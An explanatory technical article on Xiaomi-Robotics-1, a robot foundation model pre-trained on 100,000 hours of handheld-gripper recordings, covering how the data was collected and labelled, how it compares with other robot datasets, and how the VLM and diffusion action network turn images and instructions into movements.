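# Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a robot foundation model trained on 100,000 hours of manipulation data

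## What Xiaomi released and why robot training data is scarce

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 is a robot foundation model, a single neural network meant to handle many tasks on several kinds of robot. Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of phones and cars, published it in July 2026. The model takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, and it outputs the movements of a robot's arms and, if the robot has wheels, of its base. The technical report, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Guo, Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes tests on four household jobs: storing shoes, packing bags, organising tables and tidying sofas. The rooms and objects were new to the model. A mid-sized version, trained on about a fifth of the main training data, completed roughly three attempts in four. The model could also learn to refill a printer from about ten hours of demonstrations, and in one video a robot moves around a room packing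 a suitcase for more than ten minutes.

Xiaomi made three robotics announcements in three days, as 辛 (2026) recounts in *10万小时训出“开箱即用”机器人基座模型，小米国内率先验证具身智能Scaling Law* for the Chinese technology site IT168. On 14 July it gave an update on the humanoid robots in its car factory, and on 15 July it released Xiaomi-Robotics-U0, which generates images and video for training robots. On 16 July it published the Xiaomi-Robotics-1 report and promised to release the code and weights (the numbers learned in training, which others need to run the model). It put these online on 5 August, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). On 2 December it released Xiaomi-Robotics-U1, a model that edits the camera images in robot recordings, as 杨 (2026) reported in *小米发布具身领域模型 Xiaomi-Robotics-U1*.

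The Xiaomi-Robotics-1 report contains no car-assembly task, so the factory robots' success rates are not evidence about this model unless something else connects the two. 辛 presents the July announcements as one system, in which the factory robots are the body, U0 supplies data and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 is the brain. Xiaomi may plan it that way.

### From an instruction to a movement

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. In one task, someone asks a two-armed, wheeled robot in a hallway to put the white sneakers in the cabinet. The VLA receives that request, the current images from the robot's cameras, and a reading of how the robot's body is positioned, and it returns the robot's actions as numbers.

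Most of these numbers are targets for the end-effectors, the parts at the ends of a robot's arms that touch things, which in this case are grippers. For each moment in the near future, the model outputs a target position and orientation for the gripper relative to its current ones, such as a few centimetres forward and tilted down towards the heel of the shoe. A wheeled robot also needs a velocity for its base and a change in the position of its waist, and the same network outputs both. The model turns the instruction into gripper targets without a separate planning program.

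The model predicts a short run of future movements at once, called an action chunk. One good reason to do this is computing time. Xiaomi's previous robot model took 80 milliseconds to compute a chunk on a consumer graphics card, while its sensors took 30 readings a second. Two or three readings go by during every computation, so a robot that had to wait for each movement to be computed would stutter. Instead, the robot carries out the first part of a chunk, the cameras supply new images, and the model computes the next chunk from those. If the shoe has slipped out of the gripper, the new images show it on the floor, and the next chunk can start from there.

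A trajectory is a recording of the whole job, with the images and movements at each moment. VLAs learn from trajectories cut into examples, each containing the observation $o_t$ at time $t$, an instruction $l$, and the movements $a_{t:t+H}$ over the next $H$ steps. Training adjusts the network until it assigns high probability to the movements that followed, given $o_t$ and $l$.

The body that makes the movements, which roboticists call the embodiment, also matters. A person holding a gripper, a pair of arms fixed to a table and a robot on wheels can all put a shoe on a shelf, but their cameras sit at different heights, their arms have different reach, and only the wheeled robot has a base velocity to record. A network trained on data from one of them therefore can't simply run on another.

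### Why robots had no internet to learn from

Robotics lacks data for the third part of each example, the movements. A language model needs only text, because the next word in any text is already the right answer for the words before it. The internet holds vast amounts of text, and 辛 describes this data as nearly free. Images with captions are plentiful too, and a VLA benefits from them indirectly because it contains a vision-language model (VLM), a network that has learned from images and text. The VLA can therefore recognize a sneaker fairly well from the start.

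A home video of someone tidying a hallway shows the shoes and the cabinet, but it doesn't record the hand's position and angle as numbers that a robot arm could follow. Some researchers do work from first-person footage of people handling objects, but they need an extra step to map human hand motion onto a robot. Guo and colleagues treat the use of such footage as a complement to their own approach.

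Movement data has usually come from teleoperation, in which a person steers a real robot through a task while a computer records everything. An hour of recording takes at least an hour of the operator's time. It usually takes longer, because the operator also has to repeat failed attempts and look after the robot (三北, 2026, *小米扔深水炸弹*). One operator recording eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need fifty years to reach 100,000 hours. A company can hire more operators, but then it also has to buy and maintain more robots.

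The recordings are also specific to the robot that made them. Changing the arm model, or even moving the camera, changes the data that the same task produces, so a laboratory that upgrades its robots may lose part of the value of its existing data. 三北 gives this as a reason such data is hard to reuse.

Money could in principle deal with both of these problems, but the narrowness of the data looks harder to fix. Robots are heavy and awkward to carry from home to home, and Guo and colleagues describe teleoperated data as highly redundant, with most of it coming from a small range of tasks and places. For its previous model, Xiaomi recorded 338 hours of robots taking Lego apart and 400 hours of robots folding towels. The robot did learn detailed skills from this, such as flinging a towel with one hand to expose a hidden corner, but more hours of towel folding would probably teach a network little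 about handling shoes.

Xiaomi's December announcement illustrates how narrow training data limits a robot. The company had between one and eight hours of real demonstrations for each of five tasks, and it tested Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in places those demonstrations did not cover. The average success rate was 11.1%, 杨 reports, and it rose to 82.2% when the training data included versions of the recordings that U1 had edited. These percentages would fit nine attempts per task, or 5 successes in 45 compared with 37 in 45. If that guess is right, the test was small, but the gap is far too wide to be luck. The results also suggest that broad earlier training is not enough for the robot to perform a newly learned task in a new room. The demonstrations of that task seem to need some variety too.

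On the new model's project page, Xiaomi (2026) says data scarcity is the main thing that has held back the growth of robot models. Xiaomi has an obvious interest in making that claim, having just collected 100,000 hours of data, and slow computation and unreliable hardware hold robots back too. Still, the Lego and towel figures make the claim believable, though they come from Xiaomi's own accounts.

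### Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and what changed

Those figures belong to Xiaomi-Robotics-0, a model with 4.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) that Xiaomi released on 12 February 2026. Cai, Guo, He and colleagues (2026, *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*) pre-trained it on robot trajectories with about 200 million time steps and on more than 80 million image-text samples. The trajectories came from public collections such as DROID and from the team's own Lego and towel recordings. The image-text samples were included to stop the network from losing its general knowledge of pictures and language while it learned to move.

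At 30 steps a second, 200 million steps is about 1,850 hours, and the Lego and towel tasks would make up about 40% of that. The conversion is rough because the public collections may use other recording rates, but the two tasks were still a large part of the model's robot data.

Cai and colleagues mainly wanted smooth motion. A large network computes slowly, and a robot that finishes one action chunk before the next is ready has to stop and wait. Their training method let the robot keep moving while the network computed the next chunk, without a jerk between chunks. The model worked well on tasks for which it had data. In a 27 April update to the Xiaomi-Robotics-0 project page, Xiaomi (2026) showed a robot putting three sets of earbuds into their charging cases one after another, after training on 20 hours of data for that task. But each of these real-robot tasks had its own recordings, and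 the February report did not test whether the robot could tidy an unfamiliar home.

The new model keeps much of the old design. Its VLM comes from the same family, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, and the mid-sized version has 5.1 billion parameters, hardly more than its predecessor. The biggest change is the data. For pre-training, the first and longest stage, Xiaomi used over 100,000 hours of trajectories that people recorded with UMI devices, which are handheld grippers with cameras. Recording an hour of data still takes a person an hour, but they can do it in a kitchen or a shop without bringing a robot. Data from real robots is added in the second stage, post-training, which uses about 10,000 hours of data, including over 1,000 hours from handheld grippers. Robots therefore account for less than a tenth of all the hours of movement data.

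Robot data is a small share of the total, but Xiaomi still relied on it. The company recorded over 7,200 hours on its own robots for the new model, nearly ten times the 738 hours it recorded for Xiaomi-Robotics-0. When the new model does better than the old one, the increase in either robot data or handheld data could be the reason. Separating the two effects would require holding the robot data fixed and varying only the handheld data.

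Guo and colleagues ran that experiment to find out whether robot models follow scaling laws. The term comes from research on language models, whose performance improves predictably as data, computing power and network size grow together. This predictability lets a developer use small training runs to estimate what a large one will achieve and decide whether it is worth paying for. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work by the company Generalist that looked for something similar in robots, and 三北 credits Xiaomi only with the first fairly complete test in China.

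For a robot, the question has two parts. The first is whether more handheld recordings and a larger network bring the model's predicted movements closer to the ones people made. The second is whether a model with better predictions gets more shoes into the cabinet on a real robot, in a home it has no data from. Better predictions don't guarantee this, because they can be closer on average and the gripper can still miss the shoe.

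## Recording and labelling 100,000 hours of handheld-gripper data

The handheld grippers used to record Xiaomi's data follow a design called the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI). Chi, Xu and colleagues (2024) described the design in *Universal Manipulation Interface* and published plans for building the gripper. They wanted a robot arm to be able to learn from recordings made without a robot.

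### From a person's hand to a robot's arm

The original UMI gripper is a 3D-printed handle with a trigger and two soft fingers, which stay parallel and have 80 millimetres of travel. A person holds one 780-gram gripper, or two for jobs that need both hands. The parts for each cost $73, plus $298 for a GoPro camera and its accessories. Two fingers are clumsier than a hand, but they limit the person to grasps that a robot with a similar gripper can copy.

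The camera is mounted on the gripper and points past the fingers. The object fills much of the picture at that distance, so Chi and colleagues fitted a fisheye lens with a 155-degree view. In a test where a robot had to turn an espresso cup and set it on a saucer, the robot succeeded in all 20 attempts with the wide view and in 11 of 20 when the team cropped the images to 69 degrees. Two small mirrors at the edges of the view show the object from other angles, which gives the single camera some information about depth. The mirrors seem to matter less than the wide view, since the robot still succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts without them.

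Software then recovers the gripper's path from the video. Before the first demonstration, the person scans the scene for about a minute, and the software builds a map from visual details such as table edges and labels. It then locates the camera in each frame by matching the frame to the map, a method known as SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping). The GoPro's motion sensors help track movement when the picture blurs and provide the scale, which a single moving camera can't determine alone. Chi and colleagues checked the result against a motion-capture system and found average errors of 6.1 millimetres in position and 3.5 degrees in rotation. The software also uses printed markers on the fingers to measure the gripper's opening as a continuous width.

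The method struggles in front of a bare white wall, where the program has no details to match. In *RDT2*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found the original device too limited when they collected data for a robot model at Tsinghua University. They replaced SLAM with infrared tracking and machined about 100 grippers from nylon and glass fibre, because they needed stiffer, more consistent devices for long use. Xiaomi has not described the tracking in its devices, so the error figures above may not apply to them.

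The recording now contains images, a path and a finger width, but the path is in the coordinates of one particular room. A robot elsewhere has no use for the information that the gripper was 1.2 metres from a kitchen corner. UMI therefore stores each movement relative to where the gripper is at the start of it. Let $T_t$ be a matrix that holds the gripper's position and orientation at time $t$. The movement to the point $i$ steps later is

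$$a_{t+i} = T_t^{-1}\,T_{t+i}.$$

Measuring from a different origin multiplies every pose by the same matrix $G$, and $G$ cancels:

$$(G\,T_t)^{-1}(G\,T_{t+i}) = T_t^{-1}\,G^{-1}G\,T_{t+i} = a_{t+i}.$$

The result is a relative target like those Xiaomi-Robotics-1 outputs, which means the same thing for a handheld gripper and one on a robot arm. In the cup test, the robot succeeded in all 20 attempts with this format. It succeeded in only 5 with room coordinates, probably because the team could not align the map with the robot's base precisely enough. A third format, which described each step relative to the previous one, gave 16 successes because small errors add up. For *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, Xiaomi also aligned the axes of all its grippers and robot hands, so that the same numbers mean "forward" on every device.

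To use the data, Chi and colleagues put the same fingers and camera on a robot arm, in the same position relative to each other, so the robot's images look almost exactly like those from the handheld device. The arm's own controller finds the joint angles that reach each gripper target, and only this step changes when the arm is swapped for another make. The team moved the network trained on the cup task to a different arm without retraining, and the robot succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts.

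Timing also needs correcting, because a handheld recording matches each picture to the movement made at that instant, while a robot's camera, computer and motors each add a delay. Chi and colleagues measured these delays, discarded predicted movements whose time had already passed, and sent the remaining commands early. In a task that required fast movements, tossing objects into bins, the robot hit the right bin 105 times out of 120 with the correction and 69 times without it.

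Xiaomi adds egocentric cameras, which film from the person's viewpoint. The original design used only cameras attached to the grippers, and Chi and colleagues acknowledge that the object in hand often blocks the view. An egocentric camera can show the rest of the shelf and what the other hand is doing. But it probably also films human arms, which a robot doesn't have, so human and robot images would match closely only for the gripper cameras. Later training on real robots has to make up for the difference.

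### What the recordings leave out

Xiaomi calls this data "embodiment-free" on the *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* project page. This is accurate in that no robot arm is involved, but the data is still specific to the gripper's fingers and camera.

A person's arm can reach places at angles that would push a robot's joints past their limits. This caused both failures in the 20 attempts with the second arm, and Chi and colleagues think that mounting the robot elsewhere would have avoided them. Their software can delete recordings that a given robot could not follow, but it needs the robot's dimensions and base position, which a company recording for many future robots doesn't know. *FeasibleCap* (2026) gives people live guidance about a robot's limits while they record. Xiaomi mentions no such guidance or filter for its handheld data.

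The lack of base movement data is a larger gap for a household robot. When someone carries a shoe four metres down a hallway, the gripper moves four metres, but the recording doesn't separate the walking from the reaching. A wheeled robot needs separate commands for the two. When a recording has no base or waist movements, Xiaomi leaves those values out of the error that training minimizes. The network therefore learns nothing directly about driving from the 100,000 hours and has to learn it from robot data.

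The original UMI gripper also has no force sensor. Its soft fingers partly compensate because they bend as they squeeze, so a narrower opening around the same object means a firmer grip. A robot with the same fingers can reproduce that grip by copying the width. The force with which a person pushed a sponge against a plate is harder to recover, though a robot trained on UMI data still washed a dish successfully in 14 of 20 attempts, including wiping off the ketchup. Later designers evidently wanted more information about contact, as *RUMI* (2026) cites several handheld devices with touch sensing, including exUMI and ViTaMIn. Xiaomi reports only cameras and grippers.

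Despite these losses, handheld grippers have the advantage of fast recording. Chi and colleagues had the same person collect demonstrations for 15 minutes with each method. The person recorded cup demonstrations more than three times as fast with the handheld gripper as with a space mouse, a desktop controller for steering a robot arm, and could not complete any tosses with the space mouse in that time. On the cup task, the gripper was about half as fast as bare hands. These results come from one operator and an awkward controller, so the advantage over the best teleoperation equipment is probably smaller.

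### What Xiaomi recorded

Xiaomi's pre-training recordings come from more than 1,700 scenarios, including homes, shops and other commercial premises, offices, industrial sites and outdoor spaces. The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models when training robots* reproduces a Xiaomi graphic that lists 2.4 million episodes and more than 260 tasks.

An episode is one continuous recording. Dividing the hours by the number of episodes gives an average length of 2.5 minutes, which is long enough for several actions, such as opening a refrigerator, putting two things inside and closing it. The 100,000 hours equal 12,500 eight-hour days of footage. Five hundred people could record that in 25 days if their cameras ran all eight hours each day, but setting up rooms and putting objects back would make the work take considerably longer.

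The number of places may matter more than the number of hours. Three people working with Chi and colleagues recorded 1,400 cup demonstrations in 30 locations, which took 12 person-hours. A robot trained on these succeeded in 43 of 60 attempts at a café table and on top of a water fountain, neither of which appeared in the data. A second network, with the same pre-trained image component, learned only from demonstrations in one laboratory. It failed all 20 of its attempts in the new places, and the robot didn't move towards the cup. The experiment covers a single task and the second network had fewer demonstrations, but its complete failure suggests that a few hundred more recordings in the laboratory would not have solved the problem.

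Xiaomi's dataset averages about 59 hours per scenario and 385 hours per task. The company hasn't published how evenly the hours are spread or defined a scenario, which could be a single flat or a type of room. If 260 is a fair count of the tasks, the dataset covers a wider range of places than activities. But a broad category such as "tidying" could include many different activities, and outsiders can't check because the recordings are not public.

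In its technical report and on its project page, Xiaomi does not disclose who held the grippers, what the work cost or what the residents of the homes agreed to. As a rough estimate, a thousand grippers would cost $371,000 at the original device's 2024 price, and paying people $5 per hour of footage would cost $500,000, before any supervision, travel or failed recordings. The $5 rate is hypothetical and Xiaomi's hardware may have cost more, but labour was probably the larger expense.

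It is harder to guess how Xiaomi handled consent. An egocentric camera in a kitchen can record faces, letters, medicine packets and children. Liu and colleagues, who recorded in over 100 households, write that such data requires strict privacy standards and anonymisation to protect contributors. Xiaomi may well have taken such precautions, but it describes none in either document.

### Describing every clip by machine

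A UMI recording supplies the images $o_t$ and movements $a_{t:t+H}$ for a training example, but not the instruction $l$. Usually, a person watches the video, marks where each action begins and ends, and writes an instruction for each piece. Just watching all the recordings at normal speed would take 100,000 hours.

Xiaomi automated the labelling. Its software cuts every trajectory into clips of equal length, regardless of what happens in them. It then sends each clip to Qwen3.5-27B, a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters, which writes a state-transition description of how the grippers and the objects they touch change between the start and the end of the clip.

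Take a clip in which someone puts away a shoe. The following description is an invented illustration:

> The right gripper moves down to the white sneaker on the floor and closes on its heel. The sneaker rises and comes to rest on the lower shelf of the cabinet. The left gripper holds the cabinet door open throughout.

An ordinary instruction for the same clip would be "Put the white sneaker in the cabinet," which leaves the choice of hand and shelf to the robot. The description specifies both, so the network has less to infer when it predicts the movement. Xiaomi intends the network to learn first to produce whatever movement brings about a described change, and then, in post-training, to work from the shorter requests that people make.

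The descriptions also make the crude cutting possible. An arbitrary clip may contain the second half of one action and the first half of the next, and no natural instruction fits such a clip. But it is always possible to describe how the scene changed from start to end, even if the gripper only moved closer to a shoe.

Xiaomi sped up labelling mostly by keeping the VLM busy. Cutting video uses CPUs while writing descriptions uses GPUs, so a simple program would leave one group idle while the other worked. Xiaomi ran the two jobs in parallel. One set of worker threads cut clips and placed them in memory, which avoided the delay of writing them to disk, while another set kept hundreds of description requests open. Processing the whole corpus took roughly two weeks, or slightly less by 辛's account. At two weeks, the system processed about 300 hours of footage per hour.

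Xiaomi doesn't give the length of a clip. If each was ten seconds long, there were 36 million clips, and the system had to complete about 30 descriptions a second. With 300 requests running at once, each could take up to ten seconds. The reported schedule is therefore plausible for a company with many graphics processors.

#### Where fixed-length cutting can go wrong

Suppose a clip ends just as the fingers are closing on the shoe. An accurate description would stop there, but the VLM may write that the gripper lifts the shoe, because it has learned from many pictures and captions in which a hand reaching for a shoe goes on to pick it up. Training would then pair the word "lifts" with a movement that ends before the shoe leaves the floor. The next clip has the opposite problem, because it starts with the shoe already in the gripper.

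Even a correct description of a clip may not match the movement it is paired with, because training examples come from different moments in the clip. By the ninth second of a ten-second clip, most of the change has already happened, and the network has to infer from the image and the text what is left to do. This is harder than learning from text that describes only the next movement, but it may be useful, since a robot carrying out an instruction also has to track its progress.

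Scattered mistakes among millions of clip descriptions probably do little harm beyond weakening the link between words and movements. Consistent mistakes are worse because the network learns them. For instance, if the VLM regularly confused the left and right grippers when they crossed, the network would learn to confuse them too. Xiaomi has published no error rate for its descriptions, and no comparison between a model trained on fixed-length clips and one trained on clips that follow the task.

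Other teams have cut their recordings by meaning instead of into equal lengths. For LingBot-VLA, a robot model from the company Robbyant, people divided the videos into basic actions and a VLM then wrote the instructions (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*). For the second version, Qwen3.6-27B did both jobs on about 60,000 hours of data (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *From Foundation to Application*). It starts a new segment only when the object changes, the type of action changes or the robot pauses for some time, so grasping, carrying and releasing a shoe would stay together as one segment. Cutting by meaning therefore no longer requires human labour, which weakens Xiaomi's main reason for equal lengths. Equal lengths are still simpler, and they prevent the VLM from putting a boundary in the wrong place.

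Another company's work gives some support for arbitrary cuts. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes a robot model pre-trained on randomly chosen continuous stretches of recording. After seeing a single demonstration of a short task it had not practised, such as opening a jar, the model succeeded 59% of the time on average. Evidently, a model can learn useful skills without every training example starting at the beginning of a task. However, this model can use 30 seconds of past video, which may help it make sense of a stretch that begins mid-task.

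### How other teams got their hours

Xiaomi was not the first to collect handheld data on a large scale, and by July 2026 it did not have the most. In February, Liu and colleagues presented RDT2, which they trained on over 10,000 hours of UMI recordings and no robot data. Robots fitted with the matching gripper and camera could carry out simple requests, such as picking up a named object or wiping a table, though Liu and colleagues concede that the success rates were not high. Still, the test supports the basic claim behind UMI more directly than Xiaomi's results can, because Xiaomi added thousands of hours of data from its own robots before testing.

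Generalist has far more data than Xiaomi. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours in November 2025, with more than 10,000 hours added each week, enough to match Xiaomi's entire corpus in about ten weeks. By April 2026, when Generalist's *GEN-1* appeared, the total had passed half a million hours. Generalist says that people wearing low-cost devices produced the data and that neither base model was trained on robot data. It then used about an hour of robot data for each task it demonstrated, along with reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves through its own attempts. Xiaomi used 7,200 hours of robot data because it wanted a robot that could tidy a new home without further training, whereas Generalist was preparing its model for one task at a time.

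Robbyant continued to use teleoperated robots, training the first LingBot-VLA, from January 2026, on about 20,000 hours of data from nine types of two-armed robot. The second version followed in July, with 50,000 hours from 20 types, plus 10,000 hours of first-person video of people using their hands. This growth suggests that teleoperation can scale further than Xiaomi's account of the data shortage implies, at least for a team with access to many robots. The robot recordings also include joint angles, which a handheld gripper can't provide, and, for some robots, base movements.

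BAAI, a Chinese research institute, trained its Orca model on 125,000 hours of video without action labels, or records of movement, according to The Decoder. Orca is a world model, a network that learns how scenes change over time. It matched π0.5, a robot model from the American company Physical Intelligence, on five manipulation tasks. The Decoder contrasts Orca's lack of labels with Xiaomi's automatic labelling, which adds a different kind of label. Xiaomi's VLM adds text to recordings that already contain the gripper's movements, while Orca's videos have no movement data. If Orca's approach works on more than these five tasks, the special gripper becomes less important, because ordinary video is much easier to get.

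| Model | Date | Hours | Kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-0 | November 2025 | 270,000 | People with wearable devices |
| LingBot-VLA | January 2026 | about 20,000 | Teleoperated robots |
| RDT2 | February 2026 | over 10,000 | UMI grippers |
| GEN-1 | April 2026 | over 500,000 | People with wearable devices |
| LingBot-VLA 2.0 | July 2026 | 50,000 and 10,000 | Robots, and first-person video |
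| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 (pre-training) | July 2026 | over 100,000 | UMI grippers and egocentric cameras |
| Orca | by August 2026 | 125,000 | Video without action labels |

An hour in one row isn't equivalent to an hour in another, partly because teams discard different amounts of data. Wu and colleagues started with about 90,000 hours of robot data and kept 50,000. They dropped recordings that had jerky movements, showed the robot standing still more than 95% of the time, or had video that didn't match the logged positions. Xiaomi hasn't said how much handheld footage it rejected, or whether it counted its 100,000 hours before or after any such filtering.

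The activities recorded also matter. Generalist compared models pre-trained on eight datasets, which came from several partner firms and ranged from set tasks to recordings where people did whatever they liked. On tasks that need dexterity, the worst model's prediction error was about 5% higher than the best model's. Combining two of one partner's datasets gave a higher error than using either alone, although the combination did better on a second measure. Generalist concludes that data quality and diversity matter more than volume. It didn't publish the sizes of the eight datasets, so the comparison can't show how many extra hours would make up for a poorer mix.

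## How the model turns camera images and words into movements

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 uses two neural networks. The larger is the VLM, Qwen3-VL, which could answer questions about pictures before Xiaomi trained it on any movements. The smaller is a diffusion transformer (DiT), which turns random numbers into an action chunk in five steps. The DiT gets its information about the camera images and the instruction only from the VLM's internal calculations.

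### How the two networks connect

Suppose again that someone asks the robot in the hallway to put the white sneakers in the cabinet. The VLM divides the camera images into small patches and the request into words or parts of words. It represents each piece as a token, which is a list of numbers (2,560 in the mid-sized version of the model).

The tokens pass through 36 layers of computation. Within a layer, tokens exchange information through attention. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from every token, all of them shorter lists of numbers. It then compares one token's query with the keys of other tokens, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the values:

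$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, $d$ is the number of entries in each key, and the softmax function produces the weights. The token for "sneakers" can give large weights to the patches that show a shoe, and so pick up information about where the shoe is.

The VLM stores the keys and values from its layers in a KV cache. Chatbots use such a cache to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for each new word. In Xiaomi-Robotics-1, the cache also connects the VLM to the DiT. The DiT's own tokens represent the movements in the chunk and the robot's state, such as the positions of its arms and grippers. The DiT compares the movement tokens' queries with the VLM's keys as well as its own. A token for the right gripper's position half a second from now can therefore use information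 from the image patches around the heel of the shoe.

*FineART* (2026), which presents a model for two-armed robots with the same kind of connection, sets out the calculation layer by layer. In layer $l$, it amounts to

$$\text{Att}_{\text{act}}^{(l)}=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_{\text{act}}^{(l)}\,[K_{\text{vlm}}^{(l)};K_{\text{act}}^{(l)}]^\top}{\sqrt d}+M\right)[V_{\text{vlm}}^{(l)};V_{\text{act}}^{(l)}].$$

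The square brackets stack the VLM's keys or values on top of the action network's, and $M$ is a mask, a table that can block attention from any token to any other. The VLM's own attention doesn't include the action network's keys or values, so information flows only from the VLM to the action network. *π0.5* (2025) describes the same one-way flow in Physical Intelligence's robot model.

The one-way connection saves a lot of computing because the VLM runs only once per chunk and the DiT reuses the cache for all five of its steps. If the VLM's tokens could attend to the DiT's movement tokens, which change at each step, the VLM would have to run five times too. Xiaomi also saves time during training by using each pass through the VLM for four separate DiT exercises.

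Researchers call this layout a mixture of transformers, because each network has its own weights and they meet only in the attention calculation. The DiT can therefore be much narrower than the VLM, meaning that its tokens have fewer numbers. Xiaomi chose a narrow DiT to make the robot respond faster, and built the model in three sizes:

| Version | Layers in each network | VLM width | VLM parameters | DiT width | DiT parameters | Total parameters |
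|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 28 | 2,048 | 2.1 billion | 1,024 | 470 million | 2.6 billion |
| 5B | 36 | 2,560 | 4.4 billion | 1,024 | 604 million | 5.1 billion |
| 10B | 36 | 4,096 | 8.8 billion | 2,048 | 1.5 billion | 10.5 billion |

The parts add up to slightly less than the totals for the two larger versions, presumably because of rounding and a few small components. Going from 2B to 5B adds 2.3 billion parameters to the VLM and only 134 million to the DiT, so comparing those two versions mostly tests the effect of a larger VLM. The 10B version roughly doubles the size of the VLM and also doubles the width of the DiT, so either change could explain any improvement in performance.

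Xiaomi's previous model, *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, connected a VLM to a DiT in the same way, but its DiT had only 16 layers, which read the last 16 layers of the VLM's cache. Xiaomi kept that DiT short to reduce computing time. Each DiT layer in the 5B version of the new model has about 17 million parameters, so 20 more layers would account for most of the growth from 4.7 to 5.1 billion parameters. The deeper DiT can also use the VLM's early layers, which may preserve more of the fine visual detail needed to control a gripper. Xiaomi doesn't give a reason for the change or a computing time for the new model, but it probably takes somewhat longer than the old model's 80 milliseconds on the same hardware.

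### From random numbers to a movement

The model starts from random numbers, rather than outputting a movement directly, because the same scene often allows several good movements. Suppose an umbrella stand is between the gripper and the shoe, and some of the people who made the recordings went round it on the left while others went round on the right. A network trained to give one answer, with a penalty equal to the square of its error, would learn the average of the two, which would send the gripper straight into the stand.

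Xiaomi uses flow matching to let the network produce one of the good movements instead of their average. It follows the version that Liu and Gong introduced in *Flow Straight and Fast* (2022). Let $a$ be the movements in a recorded chunk. For training, the software draws a set of random numbers $\epsilon$ of the same size from a bell curve centred on zero, and mixes the two:

$$\tilde a^{\tau}=\tau a+(1-\tau)\epsilon$$

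The number $\tau$ is the timestep. The name is confusing, because $\tau$ measures how much of the noise has gone and has nothing to do with time in the robot's movement. At $\tau=0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $\tau=1$ it is the recorded chunk. In between, it lies on a straight line from one to the other. The velocity along that line is the rate at which the mixture changes as $\tau$ grows:

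$$u=\frac{d\tilde a^{\tau}}{d\tau}=a-\epsilon$$

The DiT receives the mixture, the timestep, the robot's state $s_t$ and the VLM's cache, and it has to output this velocity. Its prediction $v_\theta$ depends on the images $o_t$ and the instruction $l$ through the cache. Training reduces the squared error

$$L_{\text{Flow}}=\lVert v_\theta(o_t,l,s_t,\tilde a^{\tau},\tau)-u\rVert_2^2.$$

A robot at work has no recorded chunk to compare with. The DiT therefore begins with fresh noise, computes a velocity, moves the numbers a fifth of the way along it and computes a new velocity from the result. After five rounds it has a finished chunk. Each round is one step of Euler integration, the simplest way of following a changing velocity:

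$$a^{\tau+0.2}=a^{\tau}+0.2\,v_\theta$$

One number in the chunk might be the gripper's sideways movement, with positive values to the right. If the recorded value is 0.8 and the noise is −0.4, the velocity is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. Each of the five steps adds 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24, so the number goes from −0.4 to −0.16, 0.08, 0.32, 0.56 and finally 0.8. A real chunk contains such a number for every direction, arm and moment, and the DiT updates them all together.

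#### Why one step isn't enough

With only one good movement and a perfect velocity, a single step of 1.2 would have reached the same place. The extra steps matter when there are several good movements. In the next example, the umbrella stand is back at 0, half the recordings go to 0.8 and the other half go to −0.8. Minimising the squared error still makes the network predict an average, but now only of the recordings that fit the current mixture. For an ideal network, the arithmetic goes as follows.

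| Timestep $\tau$ | Current value | Probability of going left | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | −0.32 | 54% | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | −0.26 | 61% | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | −0.23 | 80% | −0.62 |
| 0.8 | −0.35 | over 99% | −2.23 |
| 1 | −0.80 | | |

Pure noise contains no information about which way to go, so the first velocity points at the average, 0. Following it all the way in one step would put the gripper into the stand. A fifth of the way along, the value is −0.32, which is slightly more likely to have come from a recording that went left. The next velocity therefore shifts a little to the left, and by the last step only one route is plausible. The starting noise determines which route that is, so starting from 0.4 instead of −0.4 would have ended at 0.8.

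The path in the table bends sharply near the end, and a bent path needs more steps than a straight one. Liu and Gong designed their method to keep the paths as straight as possible, and they got good results in image generation even with a single step. Xiaomi uses five steps, a compromise between speed and accuracy that it carried over from the previous model. It has not published a comparison with other numbers of steps.

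*Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (October 2026) takes a different approach to speed. In its version of π0.5, the action network starts from the ten movements the robot has just carried out instead of random noise. It generates the next ten in one step, and the robot carries out five of them before the network plans again. If the gripper is already passing the umbrella stand on the left, the network would start from leftward movements, which may largely determine the route. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 normally draws new noise for each chunk. That noise contains no information about which side the gripper was passing on, so the DiT has to infer it from the new images and the robot's state.

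#### Practising on the noisiest inputs

Training can't cover every timestep equally well, so developers have to decide where to concentrate. Xiaomi uses a rule from *π0* (2024), the report on Physical Intelligence's first robot model. For each exercise, the software draws a random number $r$ between 0 and 1 from a distribution that favours high values, and converts it into a timestep:

$$r\sim\text{Beta}(1.5,\,1),\qquad \tau=0.999\,(1-r)$$

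This puts about 65% of the exercises in the noisier half of the range, where $\tau$ is below 0.5. About 28% fall below 0.2, and only 9% are above 0.8.

For a robot, the noisy end is probably the hard part. In the first example, where 0.8 is the only good movement, the DiT has to work out 0.8 from the images, the instruction and the robot's state, because the noise contains no trace of it. Later steps can start from a mixture that already contains much of the answer. Earlier work on images concentrated on the middle timesteps, on the theory that both ends are easy. With images, a network has little left to change near the clean end, and near the noisy end it only has to learn the average picture.

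The factor of 0.999 keeps $\tau$ just below 1. This does no harm, because the DiT computes its last velocity at $\tau = 0.8$ and the final step goes from there to 1. *π0* points out that training can skip the timesteps beyond a cutoff if the final step is long enough to cover them.

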